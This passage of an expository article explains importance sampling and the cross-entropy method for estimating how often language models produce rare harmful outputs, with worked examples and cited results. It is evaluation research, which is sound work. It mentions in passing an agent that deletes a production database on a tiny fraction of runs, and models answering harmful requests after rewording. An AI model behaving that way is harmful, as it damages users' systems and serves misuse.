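# Adaptive importance sampling for estimating rare unsafe outputs of AI models

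## The quantity to be estimated and the cost of plain sampling

Importance sampling is a statistical method for estimating the probability of an event that ordinary sampling would hardly ever produce. The analyst draws samples from a different distribution, in which the event is common, and weights each sample to correct for the change. In finance and manufacturing, the analyst can often work out a suitable distribution from the structure of the problem. In adaptive importance sampling, the analyst learns it from the samples as they arrive. Since 2024, researchers have applied these methods to language models to estimate how often they produce very rare, harmful outputs.

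Rare unsafe outputs matter because people use AI models so much. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites over 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT. At that volume, a behaviour with a probability of one in a million per message would occur about 2,500 times a day, but a test with a few thousand prompts would almost certainly miss it.

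The distribution whose risk the evaluator wants to know is the target distribution, p. The event is the set of outputs that count as unsafe, and the judge is the rule, classifier or model that decides whether an output x belongs to it. Write h(x) = 1 if the judge counts x as unsafe and h(x) = 0 if not. The event probability is then

μ = Σ p(x) h(x),

where the sum runs over all possible outputs. Nobody can compute this sum directly. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, note that GPT-2 Small, a very small model by current standards, has about 10⁴⁷ possible outputs of only ten tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

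### Three versions of the event probability

The meaning of μ depends on what varies from one sample to the next. In the simplest case, the prompt is fixed and the output is random. A language model draws each token from a distribution that depends on the prompt and the tokens so far, and the probability of a whole response is the product of these token probabilities. In this case, μ is the long-run share of runs that produce an unsafe response. Yang and colleagues are concerned with agents, such as one that deletes a production database on a very small fraction of its runs. The decoding settings are part of p, so the same model has a different μ at a different sampling temperature.

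Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied the opposite case, with random prompts and a deterministic model. Their model always outputs the highest-scoring token, so any given prompt either triggers the event or does not, and μ is the probability of drawing a prompt that does. They used transformers of one, two and four layers, prompts whose tokens are statistically independent, and events of the form "the model's next token is t", with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, used the same setting. It is convenient for research but unrealistic. As the Alignment Research Center, Wu and Hilton's institute, concedes in its post *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, a developer who feared one particular token could filter it out.

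In deployment, both the prompts and the outputs vary. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the term elicitation probability for the probability that a single query produces an unsafe output. The quantity μ is the average elicitation probability over the distribution of queries. If n queries arrive independently, the chance of at least one unsafe output is 1 − (1 − μ)ⁿ. A μ of one in a million could mean that every query carries that risk, or that one query in a million produces the unsafe output every time, and a developer would respond differently to the two cases.

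The probability of a harmful output for one prompt is also not a reliable estimate of the probability across traffic. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used another model to reword harmful requests without attempting a jailbreak. For one request, about spreading xenophobic attitudes, they estimated a probability of 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ that Llama-3.1-8B would answer harmfully, but for the worst of 25 rewordings the estimate was 0.28.

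It is not always clear which μ a published figure estimates. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the example of the Claude 2 model card, in which Anthropic reported harmful responses to 4 of 328 prompts after sampling five responses to each. This count gives a rate per prompt, but users receive individual responses, and the published numbers are not enough to calculate the rate per response.

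### The judge

The judge defines the event and therefore μ. Kaur points out that a stricter judge produces a higher rate from the same model. The definition can be elaborate. For example, ARC suggests formalising "the model writes buggy code" as the event that GPT-4, shown the code and asked whether it contains bugs, ends its answer with "yes".

Judges make mistakes, and for rare events the false alarms matter far more than the misses. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, work this out for Pinterest, where a language model labels a daily sample of content. If the judge catches a share r of the true events and wrongly flags a share f of everything else, the measured rate is

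rμ + f(1 − μ).

If the true rate of unsafe outputs is 0.1% and the judge wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless outputs, about half of the flagged outputs are harmless. At μ = 10⁻⁶, a judge that wrongly flags one harmless output in ten thousand gives a measured rate of about 10⁻⁴, a hundred times the true rate.

The standard correction, which Dobi and colleagues take from epidemiology, solves the formula for μ and gives (measured rate − f)/(r − f). *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) also corrects for the judge's errors, using error rates estimated from human-labelled examples. Such corrections help little when the event is very rare. To estimate a μ of 10⁻⁶ to within 10% when f is 10⁻⁴, the evaluator would have to know f to within 10⁻⁷, which takes about ten billion labelled harmless outputs. Having people read the flagged outputs is more practical, at least for those that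 move the estimate most, as Pinterest does when its daily figure jumps. No sampling method removes the problem. Importance sampling estimates the probability that the judge flags an output, so its relevance depends on the judge's accuracy.

### The cost of plain sampling

Plain sampling means drawing N outputs from p itself and reporting the fraction that the judge flags. Each sample contributes 1 with probability μ and 0 otherwise, so its mean is μ and its variance is μ(1 − μ). The average of N independent samples has variance μ(1 − μ)/N. Dividing the standard deviation by μ gives the relative error:

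√(μ(1 − μ)/N) / μ = √((1 − μ)/(Nμ)) ≈ 1/√(Nμ).

The evaluator expects to see Nμ events, so the relative error is about 1/√(Nμ). A relative error of 10% requires about a hundred events, however rare they are, but rarer events take more samples to collect.

| Event probability μ | Samples per expected event | Samples for 10% relative error | Chance of no event in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 100 | 10 thousand | practically 0 |
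| 10⁻⁴ | 10 thousand | 1 million | 37% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 100 thousand | 10 million | 90% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1 million | 100 million | 99% |
| 10⁻⁹ | 1 billion | 100 billion | 99.999% |

The literature on rare events uses relative error because absolute error would look small in all these cases. For example, an estimate of zero for a probability of 10⁻⁹ is off by only 10⁻⁹. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) counts an estimate of zero as a substantial error. Zero is also the most likely result of plain sampling when μ is tiny.

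Researchers often accept relative errors above 10%. Liu and colleagues estimate that measuring a probability near 10⁻⁵ takes about a million samples, which would yield about ten events and a relative error of about 32%. Wu and Hilton obtained their reference values by running 2³² random prompts, over four billion, through each model. That is ample for their most common events, but an event with probability 10⁻⁹ would occur only about four times, giving its reference value a relative error near 50%. Running this many prompts was feasible only because the models were tiny.

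### Zero events

An evaluator who sees no events at all can still set an upper limit on μ. The chance of no event in N independent samples is (1 − μ)ᴺ. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, who had small drug trials in mind, set this chance equal to α and solve for the rate, which gives an upper limit of 1 − α^(1/N) at confidence 1 − α. For 95% confidence α is 0.05, and because ln(0.05) is about −3, the limit is close to 3/N. (Samples with unequal weights need other limits.)

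The upper limit on the failure rate falls slowly as clean samples accumulate. Kaur calculates that 520 prompts without a harmful response show only that the rate is below 0.57%, or one in 174. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) estimates that certifying a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ takes about three billion runs, all of them clean. Supporting a limit of 10⁻⁶ takes three million clean samples, and even a model whose true rate is half that limit would pass this test only 22% of the time.

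Observing zero events also does not show how far the true probability is below the limit. Wu and Hilton remark that a sample mean of zero cannot distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰. The limit holds only for the distribution that the evaluator sampled. Kaur stresses that finding no unsafe outputs on benchmark prompts does not bound the rate over real traffic unless something links the two distributions.

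An experiment by Angell and colleagues shows how misleading a small sample can be. They gave five safety-trained models the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT, a misuse benchmark, without adding jailbreaks. First they took one greedy response per request, with the model choosing its most probable token at each step. Then they drew 10,000 responses per request at temperature 1.0, over three million for each model. A fine-tuned judge scored every response from 0 to 1, and they counted responses scoring 0.75 or more as harmful.

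| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy response | Requests with at least one harmful response in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B are level on the greedy test and ten points apart after repeated sampling. However, the right-hand column counts a request if even one of its 10,000 responses is judged harmful, so it is very sensitive to false alarms. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000 would put 63% of safe requests in that column. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make mistakes, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. For each request that never produced a harmful response, 10,000 samples give an upper limit of 3 × 10⁻⁴ on the probability of one, which is still high for a model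 with millions of users.

### The importance sampling identity

The way around the cost is to sample from another distribution q, the proposal, under which unsafe outputs are more common. Each sampled output x gets the weight w(x) = p(x)/q(x), and the estimate is the average of the weighted verdicts:

μ̂ = (1/N) Σ w(xᵢ) h(xᵢ), with x₁, …, x_N drawn from q.

The estimate is unbiased, which means that it equals μ on average over repetitions of the whole procedure, at any N. Every term has the same expectation, so it is enough to compute one, summing over the outputs that q can produce:

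E(w(x) h(x)) = Σ q(x) · (p(x)/q(x)) · h(x)

= Σ p(x) h(x) = μ.

The last step requires q(x) to be positive wherever p(x) is positive and h(x) = 1, so that no part of the event drops out of the sum. Yang and colleagues state the condition in this form. Angell and colleagues require q to be positive wherever p is, which is stricter than necessary because harmless outputs contribute zero to the sum. If q misses part of the event, the estimate falls short of μ on average by exactly the probability of the missing part under p.

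The evaluator must also be able to compute the weights. For a fixed prompt, p(x) and q(x) are both products of token probabilities, so anyone with access to the two models' output probabilities can compute them. A proposal over prompts also requires the probability of each prompt under the target, which Parulekar and Liu list as a drawback of the method. Nobody knows that probability for real user traffic. When prompts and outputs are both random, the evaluator can draw prompts from the traffic and use a proposal only for the responses, so that the probability of the prompt cancels from the weight.

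### Unbiased, consistent and low-variance

An unbiased estimator can still be wrong in nearly every run. Suppose the event consists of two outputs, A and B, each with probability 5 × 10⁻⁷ under the target, so that μ = 10⁻⁶. If the proposal draws A and B with probability 0.5 each, both have weight 10⁻⁶ and every sample gives exactly μ. If it instead draws A with probability 0.999 and B with probability 0.001, the weight of A is about 5 × 10⁻⁷ and that of B is 5 × 10⁻⁴. In about 90% of runs with 100 samples, B never appears, so the evaluator sees 100 identical contributions and an estimate of about half μ. In most of the other runs, B appears once and the estimate is about 5.5 times μ. The average over all runs is still exactly μ.

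If the proposal never draws B, the support condition fails. Every run then gives an estimate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ with zero variance, and drawing more samples will not correct it.

An estimate is consistent if it converges to the truth as N grows, a property separate from unbiasedness. For example, adding one imaginary event and one imaginary non-event to the count from plain sampling gives the estimate (K + 1)/(N + 2) for K events in N samples. This converges to μ, but at N = 100 and μ = 10⁻⁶ its average is nearly ten thousand times too high. Liu and colleagues prove separately that their own estimator is unbiased at any finite N and that it is consistent. Neither property guarantees a useful answer from a limited number of samples. Parulekar and Liu observe that importance sampling over prompts is unbiased in principle but often returns zero for the rarest events, because the search never finds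 a prompt that triggers them.

The evaluator also needs a low relative variance, which is the variance of one sample's contribution divided by μ². Dividing this by the number of samples, N, gives the squared relative error. For plain sampling, the relative variance is (1 − μ)/μ, or about a million at μ = 10⁻⁶. A proposal with a relative variance of 10 would give a 10% error with a thousand samples instead of a hundred million.

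Such a proposal has to favour the unsafe outputs in roughly the right proportions, but the evaluator doesn't know at the start which outputs are unsafe or how probable each is, and can find out only by sampling. This raises the questions of whether the evaluator can learn a good proposal while sampling, and whether the estimate stays right on average if each new proposal depends on the history, meaning everything drawn and observed up to that point.

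## The ideal proposal and what determines the variance

Every event has one best proposal, under which a single sample gives μ exactly. An evaluator cannot use it, because its formula contains μ. Learning methods still try to approximate it, and how a real proposal differs from it determines how many samples an estimate needs.

### The zero-variance proposal

Each sample contributes w(x)h(x), and the average contribution is μ. The variance is zero only if all contributions are equal, so each of them must be μ. A harmless output contributes 0, so the proposal must never produce one. An unsafe output contributes p(x)/q(x), which must equal μ. Solving for q gives the zero-variance proposal:

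q*(x) = p(x)h(x)/μ.

This is the target distribution restricted to the event and divided by μ, so that its probabilities add up to 1. It multiplies the probability of every unsafe output by the same factor, 1/μ, so the unsafe outputs keep their relative probabilities. The weight of any output drawn from it is

p(x)/q*(x) = p(x) / (p(x)/μ) = μ.

However, computing even one weight requires q*(x), and therefore μ. Conversely, anyone who knew q*(x) for a single unsafe output could divide p(x) by it to get μ without sampling. One can draw from q* without knowing μ by running the model and keeping only the outputs that the judge flags. But this takes 1/μ runs per unsafe output on average, the same as plain sampling, and the weights would still be unknown.

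The formula extends to judges that give a score instead of a verdict. *Asymptotic optimality of adaptive importance sampling* (Delyon and Portier, 2018) gives the general rule that the best proposal is proportional to the absolute value of the quantity being summed. If the judge scores harm from 0 to 1 and the evaluator wants the average score, the ideal proposal is the target probability times the score, divided by that average, and the resulting estimate again has zero variance.

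A common variant of importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of by N, so it can be used when p is known only up to a constant. Its ideal proposal is different, proportional to p(x)|h(x) − μ|. For a rare event, this puts half of the samples inside the event and half outside. If all the samples were inside, the numerator and denominator would be equal and the estimate would always be 1. Even with this proposal, the relative variance is about 4 in large samples. Delyon and Portier recommend the variant in general, even where the constant is known. For rare outputs of a language model, however, the evaluator can compute the probabilities exactly and so can use the ordinary estimator, whose variance can be near zero.

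### Scarcity and dispersion

A real proposal can fall short of the ideal in two ways. It can produce harmless outputs, or it can produce unsafe outputs in the wrong proportions. Yang and colleagues split the relative variance into one term for each.

Let r be the probability of the event under the proposal. For an unsafe output x, let a(x) = p(x)/μ be its share of the event under the target, and b(x) = q(x)/r its share under the proposal. The weight is then w(x) = μa(x)/(r b(x)). Squaring the contributions, averaging over the proposal and dividing by μ² gives

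E(w²h)/μ² = (1/r) Σ a(x)²/b(x),

where the sum runs over the event. The sum equals 1 + χ², where χ² = Σ (a(x) − b(x))²/b(x) is the chi-square divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. It is zero only if the shares agree everywhere. Subtracting 1, the squared mean after division by μ², gives

relative variance = (1 − r)/r + χ²/r.

The first term is event scarcity, which has the same form as the relative variance of plain sampling, with r in place of μ. The second term is weight dispersion, which comes from unequal weights among the unsafe outputs. Plain sampling has no weight dispersion because it draws unsafe outputs in the correct proportions by definition, but its scarcity term is very large.

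For example, if an event consists of two outputs, A with probability 9 × 10⁻⁵ and B with probability 10⁻⁵, then μ = 10⁻⁴, and the ideal proposal samples A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time.

| Proposal probabilities of A and B | r | Scarcity | Dispersion | Relative variance | Samples for 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00009 and 0.00001 (plain sampling) | 0.0001 | 9,999 | 0 | 9,999 | 1 million |
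| 0.09 and 0.01 | 0.1 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 900 |
| 0.45 and 0.05 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 100 |
| 0.499 and 0.001 | 0.5 | 1 | 9.6 | 10.6 | 1,060 |
| 0.998 and 0.002 | 1 | 0 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 480 |

The third and fourth proposals both hit the event half the time, but the fourth needs more than ten times as many samples. It is slightly worse than the second, which hits the event only one time in ten. Under the fourth proposal, A has a weight of 1.8μ and B a weight of 100μ, so the estimate depends on how often an output with a probability of one in a thousand appears. With 1,060 samples, B is absent from about 35% of runs, and those runs underestimate μ by about 10%.

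Once the hit rate is reasonably high, it is therefore a poor measure of a proposal. Going from r = 0.5 to r = 1 removes a scarcity of only 1 and halves the dispersion, but dispersion has no upper limit. Dispersion comes from the sum Σ a²/b, in which each output adds its true share of the event times the factor by which the proposal under-represents it. B has a share of 0.1 and the fourth proposal under-represents it by a factor of 50, so it adds 5. An output with a share of 0.01, under-represented by a factor of 10,000, would add 100.

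### The ideal proposal, token by token

A language model does not choose whole outputs from a list, so a usable proposal has to say how to choose the next token. Let g(s) be the probability that an output beginning with the tokens s ends up in the event when the tested model writes the rest. Before the first token, g is μ. For a finished output it is 1 or 0, according to the verdict. The zero-variance proposal chooses the next token t with probability

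q*(t | s) = p(t | s) g(st)/g(s),

where st is s followed by t. In other words, it multiplies each next-token probability by the chance of reaching the event from there, then renormalises. The denominator is the right normalising constant because g(s) is the average of g(st) over the model's own next tokens. Multiplied along a whole output, the ratios of g cancel except for the last value and the first, which leaves p(x)h(x)/μ.

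Suppose that the model begins its answer to a harmful request with "Sure" 1% of the time and "Sorry" 99% of the time. An unsafe output follows "Sure" with probability 0.009 and "Sorry" with probability about 0.00001. These two routes to an unsafe output then have the probabilities of A and B above. The ideal proposal starts with "Sure" with probability 0.01 × 0.009/0.0001 = 0.9 and with "Sorry" with probability 0.1, because a tenth of the unsafe outputs begin with an apparent refusal. A proposal that always started with "Sure" would produce unsafe outputs more often than plain sampling, but its estimate would be 10% too low on average.

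*Asymptotic Robustness of Estimators in Rare-Event Simulation* (L'Ecuyer, Blanchet and colleagues, 2010) gives the formula for any process that moves randomly from state to state until it either reaches a rare set of states or fails to. A language model is such a process if the state is all the text so far. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) derives the same formula for language models, with a general scoring function in place of the verdict.

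Computing g exactly would mean summing over every possible continuation, which is as hard as computing μ, but an approximation can be useful. *Effective Approximation of Zero-Variance Simulation in a Reliability Setting* (2007) proposes approximating the corresponding function for models of equipment failure, and Zhao and colleagues train a network to do so for text (a later section covers such learned estimates). The approximation only has to get the relative values of the possible next tokens right, because renormalising removes any error factor they all share.

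The ideal proposal also matches the model's own distribution at many tokens. Where the choice of the next token t has no effect on the chance of reaching the event, g(st) is the same for every t and q* equals p. A proposal that changes the model's style, vocabulary or punctuation in ways unrelated to the event therefore makes the importance weights more dispersed.

### Why long outputs are harder

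The weight of an output is the product of the ratios p/q at each token, so errors multiply. Suppose that at every step the ideal proposal chooses between two tokens with equal probability, while the proposal in use chooses them with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45. One step multiplies the average squared contribution by

0.5²/0.55 + 0.5²/0.45 ≈ 1.0101.

Over L such steps the relative variance is about 1.0101ᴸ − 1, which is 1.7 for 100 tokens, about 150 for 500 and about 23,000 for 1,000. A 10% relative error would require about 170, 15,000 and 2.3 million samples respectively, even though the proposal never produces a harmless output and is only five percentage points off at each step.

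A proposal can match the ideal closely at most tokens and still give an output a very large weight. Yang and colleagues point out that severe under-representation at one step, or moderate under-representation at several, can be enough. If the ideal proposal makes a certain choice at one step half the time and the proposal in use makes it once in a thousand, every output that includes that choice has its weight multiplied by 500 relative to the ideal.

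### Efficiency as the event gets rarer

Theoretical work on rare events usually studies how fast the required computation grows over a sequence of problems in which μ shrinks towards zero. L'Ecuyer and colleagues describe the two usual criteria. One is bounded relative error, which means that the estimator's relative variance stays below some fixed limit however small μ becomes. According to *On the Efficient Simulation of the Left-Tail of the Sum of Correlated* (2017), the number of runs needed for a fixed accuracy then "remains bounded". An event with a probability of 10⁻⁹ might need more runs than one with a probability of 10⁻³, but only up to a limit that doesn't depend on the probability.

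Logarithmic efficiency is weaker. Writing Y for one sample's contribution, it requires that

ln E(Y²) / (2 ln μ) → 1 as μ → 0.

Since E(Y²) can never be less than μ², the ratio's limit cannot exceed 1. For plain sampling, E(Y²) = μ and the ratio is always one half. Logarithmic efficiency allows the relative variance to grow without limit, as long as it grows more slowly than any positive power of 1/μ. For example, an estimator with relative variance (ln μ)² is logarithmically efficient but does not have bounded relative error. Its relative variance rises from about 48 at μ = 10⁻³ to about 430 at μ = 10⁻⁹, while that of plain sampling rises a millionfold.

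The difference between the two criteria affects how a proposal should be built. L'Ecuyer and colleagues consider the probability that the average of n independent random steps exceeds some level well above its mean. The classical proposal shifts the distribution of every step by the same amount. With the right shift it is logarithmically efficient, but it never has bounded relative error. The sum of its steps typically exceeds n times that level by an amount of order √n, while under the ideal proposal the excess stays bounded. For normally distributed steps, a proposal that recalculates the shift at each step from the distance left to cover achieves bounded relative error. The analogue for a language model would be a proposal that adapts to the text it has generated so far and stops steering toward the event once it is certain to occur.

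Neither criterion can certify a particular evaluation, because both describe a limit and an evaluator has only one model and one event. No theorem of this kind covers a neural network's outputs. L'Ecuyer and colleagues also show that bounded relative error does not guarantee a reliable error bar, because the evaluator has to estimate the variance from the same samples. Estimating it reliably requires control over higher moments of the contributions, and the relative variance is often harder to estimate than the mean.

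### When variance is too strict

A proposal can also work even though its estimate has infinite variance. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) studies the event that a normally distributed quantity exceeds a high threshold. Its proposal is the normal distribution closest to the ideal proposal in Kullback–Leibler divergence, defined below. The estimate converges to μ as the number of samples grows, however slowly it grows and however fast μ shrinks. But the paper's formulas imply that the estimate's variance is infinite. The proposal is narrower than the target, so the weights grow without limit far beyond the threshold, where hardly any of the event's probability lies.

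Choi and Glynn (2025), in *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations*, describe a similar case, in which the event occurs when an average is either too high or too low, and too low is far less likely. A proposal aimed at the high side can have infinite variance because of the low side, so plain sampling would be the better method if judged by variance. In practice, the proposal often does better. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* proposes judging an estimator by the probability that its relative error is large. All the estimators it studies pass a strong version of this test but fail logarithmic efficiency.

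This is reassuring only if the outputs with huge weights contribute a negligible share of μ. The mathematics guarantees that in these examples, but an evaluator of a language model has no such guarantee. Samples that contain none of those outputs look the same whether their share of μ is a billionth or a half.

### How many samples the divergence requires

The Kullback–Leibler divergence D from the ideal proposal q* to the proposal in use q is the average of ln(q*(x)/q(x)) over outputs x drawn from q*. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that estimating μ with small relative error takes about e^D samples if the log ratio does not vary too much around its average. With many times more samples, the expected relative error is small, and with many times fewer, the estimate will almost certainly be too low.

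For plain sampling, q*(x)/p(x) is 1/μ for every unsafe output, so e^D = 1/μ, the familiar cost of waiting for one event. For other proposals, Beh and colleagues show that D splits in much the same way as the variance:

D = −ln r + D_within,

where D_within is the divergence between the two distributions inside the event. The required sample size is therefore 1/r, the wait for one hit, times e^(D_within), the price of wrong proportions. Since D_within cannot be negative, a proposal with a small divergence must also hit the event often. The converse is false, and Beh and colleagues prove that the expected number of hits can grow without limit while the estimate still fails to converge to μ.

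The required sample size grows exponentially with length because D is in the exponent. Chatterjee and Diaconis compare two coin-tossing distributions and find that D and the logarithm of the variance-based sample size both grow in proportion to the number of tosses, but the logarithm grows faster. In the example with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, each token adds about 0.005 to D. For 1,000 tokens, D is about 5 and e^D is about 150, while the relative variance is about 23,000. However, e^D understates the sample size needed here. The log ratio has a standard deviation of about 3.2 over 1,000 tokens, and a value one standard deviation above the average already corresponds to about 3,700 samples.

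The result is a guide to orders of magnitude in large problems, and it is unreliable for small ones. For the proposal that gave A and B probabilities of 0.499 and 0.001, e^D is less than 3, but three samples will probably not include B. e^D is this small because the logarithm reduces B's ratio of 100 to 4.6, and B has only a tenth of the weight in the average. Chatterjee and Diaconis say that they did not try to find tight error bounds. Even with e¹⁰ (about 22,000) times the nominal number of samples, their bound on the expected relative error is at least 8%.

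Beh and colleagues replace the average with an exact condition. Along a sequence of problems, the ratio of the estimate to μ converges to 1 if and only if q*(x)/q(x), for an output x drawn from q*, becomes negligible compared with N. Roughly, N must be well above this ratio for the outputs that make up nearly all of the event's probability. The ratio is 1.8 for A and 100 for B, so N must be well above 100. A few hundred samples are not enough, because the proposal draws B only once in a thousand samples on average. The evaluator needs about 700 samples for an even chance of drawing B and about 3,000 for a 95% chance.

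Choi and Glynn derived the same exponential law for sums of many independent steps. They also showed that, with too few samples, the estimate either is zero or settles near the probability of only the part of the event that the proposal reaches within the budget. Such an estimate can look stable, with many hits and moderate weights, even though no sample has yet landed in the most probable part of the event.

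An evaluator cannot use any of these formulas to calculate in advance how many samples to draw, because D, like μ, depends on the unknown distribution inside the event. The formulas are more useful for choosing between proposals. Chatterjee and Diaconis suggest picking the member of a candidate family that has the smallest divergence, which is the principle of the cross-entropy method.

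## Learning a proposal from samples: cross-entropy and variance minimisation

The cross-entropy method uses weighted samples to find the proposal with the smallest divergence within a family that is easy to sample from. *A Tutorial on the Cross-Entropy Method* (De Boer, Kroese and colleagues, 2005) traces the method to an algorithm that Reuven Rubinstein published in 1997 for rare events in random networks. That algorithm minimised the variance of the estimate. In 1999 Rubinstein replaced the variance with the divergence, which made the calculations much simpler.

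### From the divergence to an update rule

Write q_v for the proposal with parameter v, which may be one number or a long list of them. The divergence from the zero-variance proposal q* to q_v is

D = Σ q*(x) ln q*(x) − Σ q*(x) ln q_v(x).

Only the second sum depends on v, so the best v is the one that makes this sum largest. Substituting q*(x) = p(x)h(x)/μ turns it into

(1/μ) Σ p(x) h(x) ln q_v(x).

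The factor 1/μ is the same for every v and has no effect on which v wins, so the evaluator can drop it. The method can therefore aim at q* without knowing μ. What remains is an average over the target distribution, and the evaluator can estimate it by importance sampling from whatever proposal is currently in use. Given N samples with weights w(xᵢ), the new v is the one that maximises

(1/N) Σ w(xᵢ) h(xᵢ) ln q_v(xᵢ).

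This is maximum likelihood, the standard way to fit a distribution to data, applied to the unsafe outputs with each output counted in proportion to its weight.

For many families the maximum has a simple formula. If q_v is the exponential distribution with mean v, then ln q_v(x) = −ln v − x/v, and setting the derivative to zero gives

v = Σ w(xᵢ) h(xᵢ) xᵢ / Σ w(xᵢ) h(xᵢ),

the weighted average of the samples that hit the event. Kroese, Rubinstein and Glynn (2013), in *The Cross-Entropy Method for Estimation*, derive the same kind of formula for the whole class of exponential families, which includes the normal and binomial distributions. For a variable with a finite list of possible values, the new probability of each value is its weighted share among the events.

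That last rule can accidentally set a probability to zero. Suppose the event consists of output A, with 90% of its probability, and output B, with 10%. If a round of learning produces 20 samples of the event, each with a 10% chance of being B, there is a 12% chance that none of them is B. The update then gives B a probability of zero, no later round can draw it, and the final estimate is 10% too low on average. A common safeguard is to set the new parameter to α times the fitted value plus 1 − α times the old one. With α = 0.7, B would keep 30% of its previous probability even if none of the samples were B. De Boer and colleagues found that values of α between 0.4 and 0.9 worked best in optimisation problems, where a probability that reaches 0 or 1 often stays there permanently.

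### Rising thresholds

The update learns only from samples in which the event occurs. De Boer and colleagues estimate that learning directly from target samples works down to a μ of about 10⁻⁵. Below that, almost every h(xᵢ) is zero, and if all of them are, the formula divides zero by zero.

The multilevel form of the method gets started by learning from easier events. It needs a score S(x) that measures how close an output comes to being unsafe, with the event defined as S(x) ≥ γ. A judge that answers only yes or no provides no such score. A judge that rates harm from 0 to 1, like the one Angell and colleagues used, does. The procedure is as follows:

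1. Draw N samples from the current proposal, which in the first round is the target distribution itself.
2. Find the score that only the top share ρ of the samples reach, with ρ usually between 1% and 10%. Use this as a temporary threshold, or use γ if the score is already higher than γ.
3. Update v from the samples at or above the threshold, weighting each by the ratio of its target probability to its probability under the current proposal.
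4. Repeat until the threshold reaches γ. Then draw a new and usually larger sample from the last proposal and compute the estimate from it.

(Whether the evaluator may also count the samples from the learning rounds is a separate problem, since each new proposal depends on them.)

The weights in the third step make the method fit the proposal to the target distribution above the threshold. Without them, it would fit the top scorers in the proportions that the current proposal produces. People who use the cross-entropy method for optimisation leave the weights out, because they want only the best item and don't need to estimate a probability.

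With ρ at 10%, the update ignores nine samples in ten. *Cross-entropy-based importance sampling with failure-informed dimension reduction for rare event simulation* (Uribe, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2020) uses a refinement that replaces the sharp threshold with an S-shaped function of the score, so that every sample contributes. The curve becomes steeper each round until it is close to the original yes-or-no event. The algorithm chooses each new steepness so that the weights vary by a preset amount, which prevents it from moving too far in one round.

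### An example in full

Let X have an exponential distribution with mean 1, and let the event be X ≥ 20, which has probability μ = e⁻²⁰ ≈ 2.06 × 10⁻⁹. The proposals are the exponential distributions with mean v, the score is X, and ρ is 10%. Suppose each round has unlimited samples, so that there is no sampling noise.

A draw from a proposal with mean v exceeds v ln 10, or about 2.3v, one time in ten, so v ln 10 is the next threshold. The new mean is the average of X under the target, given that X exceeds this threshold. The target is exponential with mean 1 and therefore memoryless, so the average excess over any threshold is 1. The new mean is therefore the threshold plus 1.

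The second moment of one sample's contribution is the integral of e⁻²ˣ · v eˣᐟᵛ from 20 upwards. Dividing by μ² and subtracting 1 gives

relative variance = v² e^(20/v) / (2v − 1) − 1.

| Round | Threshold | New proposal mean | Chance that a sample hits X ≥ 20 | Relative variance | Samples for 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 1 | 2.06 × 10⁻⁹ | 4.9 × 10⁸ | 4.9 × 10¹⁰ |
| 1 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 0.2% | 829 | 83,000 |
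| 2 | 7.6 | 8.6 | 10% | 46 | 4,600 |
| 3 | 19.8 | 20.8 | 38% | 27 | 2,700 |
| 4 | 20 | 21 | 39% | 27 | 2,700 |

Four rounds reduce the number of samples needed from 49 billion to about 2,700. Most of the reduction comes in the first two rounds, before the threshold gets close to 20. The final mean doesn't have to be exact, since any value between 15 and 30 gives a relative variance below 29. A moderately noisy learning phase would therefore do little harm here.

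The figure of 27 comes from the choice of family, so more learning would not lower it. Event scarcity accounts for only 1.6 of it, and weight dispersion accounts for the other 25. The weights are dispersed because samples that pass 20 exceed it by 21 on average under the proposal, but by 1 under the target. The zero-variance proposal is 20 plus an exponential variable with mean 1, and no exponential distribution that starts at zero resembles it. The family would contain the zero-variance proposal if its starting point could also vary.

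De Boer and colleagues report an example with sampling noise. Five links in a network have random, exponentially distributed lengths, and the event is that the shortest route across the network has a length of at least 2. With 1,000 samples per round and ρ at 10%, the threshold rose from 0.575 to 2 in five rounds. The method raised the mean length of the first link from 0.25 to 1.69 but barely changed that of the third, from 0.10 to 0.13, so the learned parameters also indicated which links matter for the event. A final 100,000 samples gave an estimate of 1.34 × 10⁻⁵ with a relative error of 3%. Plain sampling needed 100 million samples and about 2,000 times the computing time for the same accuracy.

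### Minimising the variance directly

Variance is what the evaluator ultimately pays for, so it would seem more natural to minimise that. Since μ is fixed, this means minimising the second moment of a contribution, which the evaluator can also estimate from samples of the current proposal:

(1/N) Σ h(xᵢ) w_v(xᵢ) w(xᵢ),

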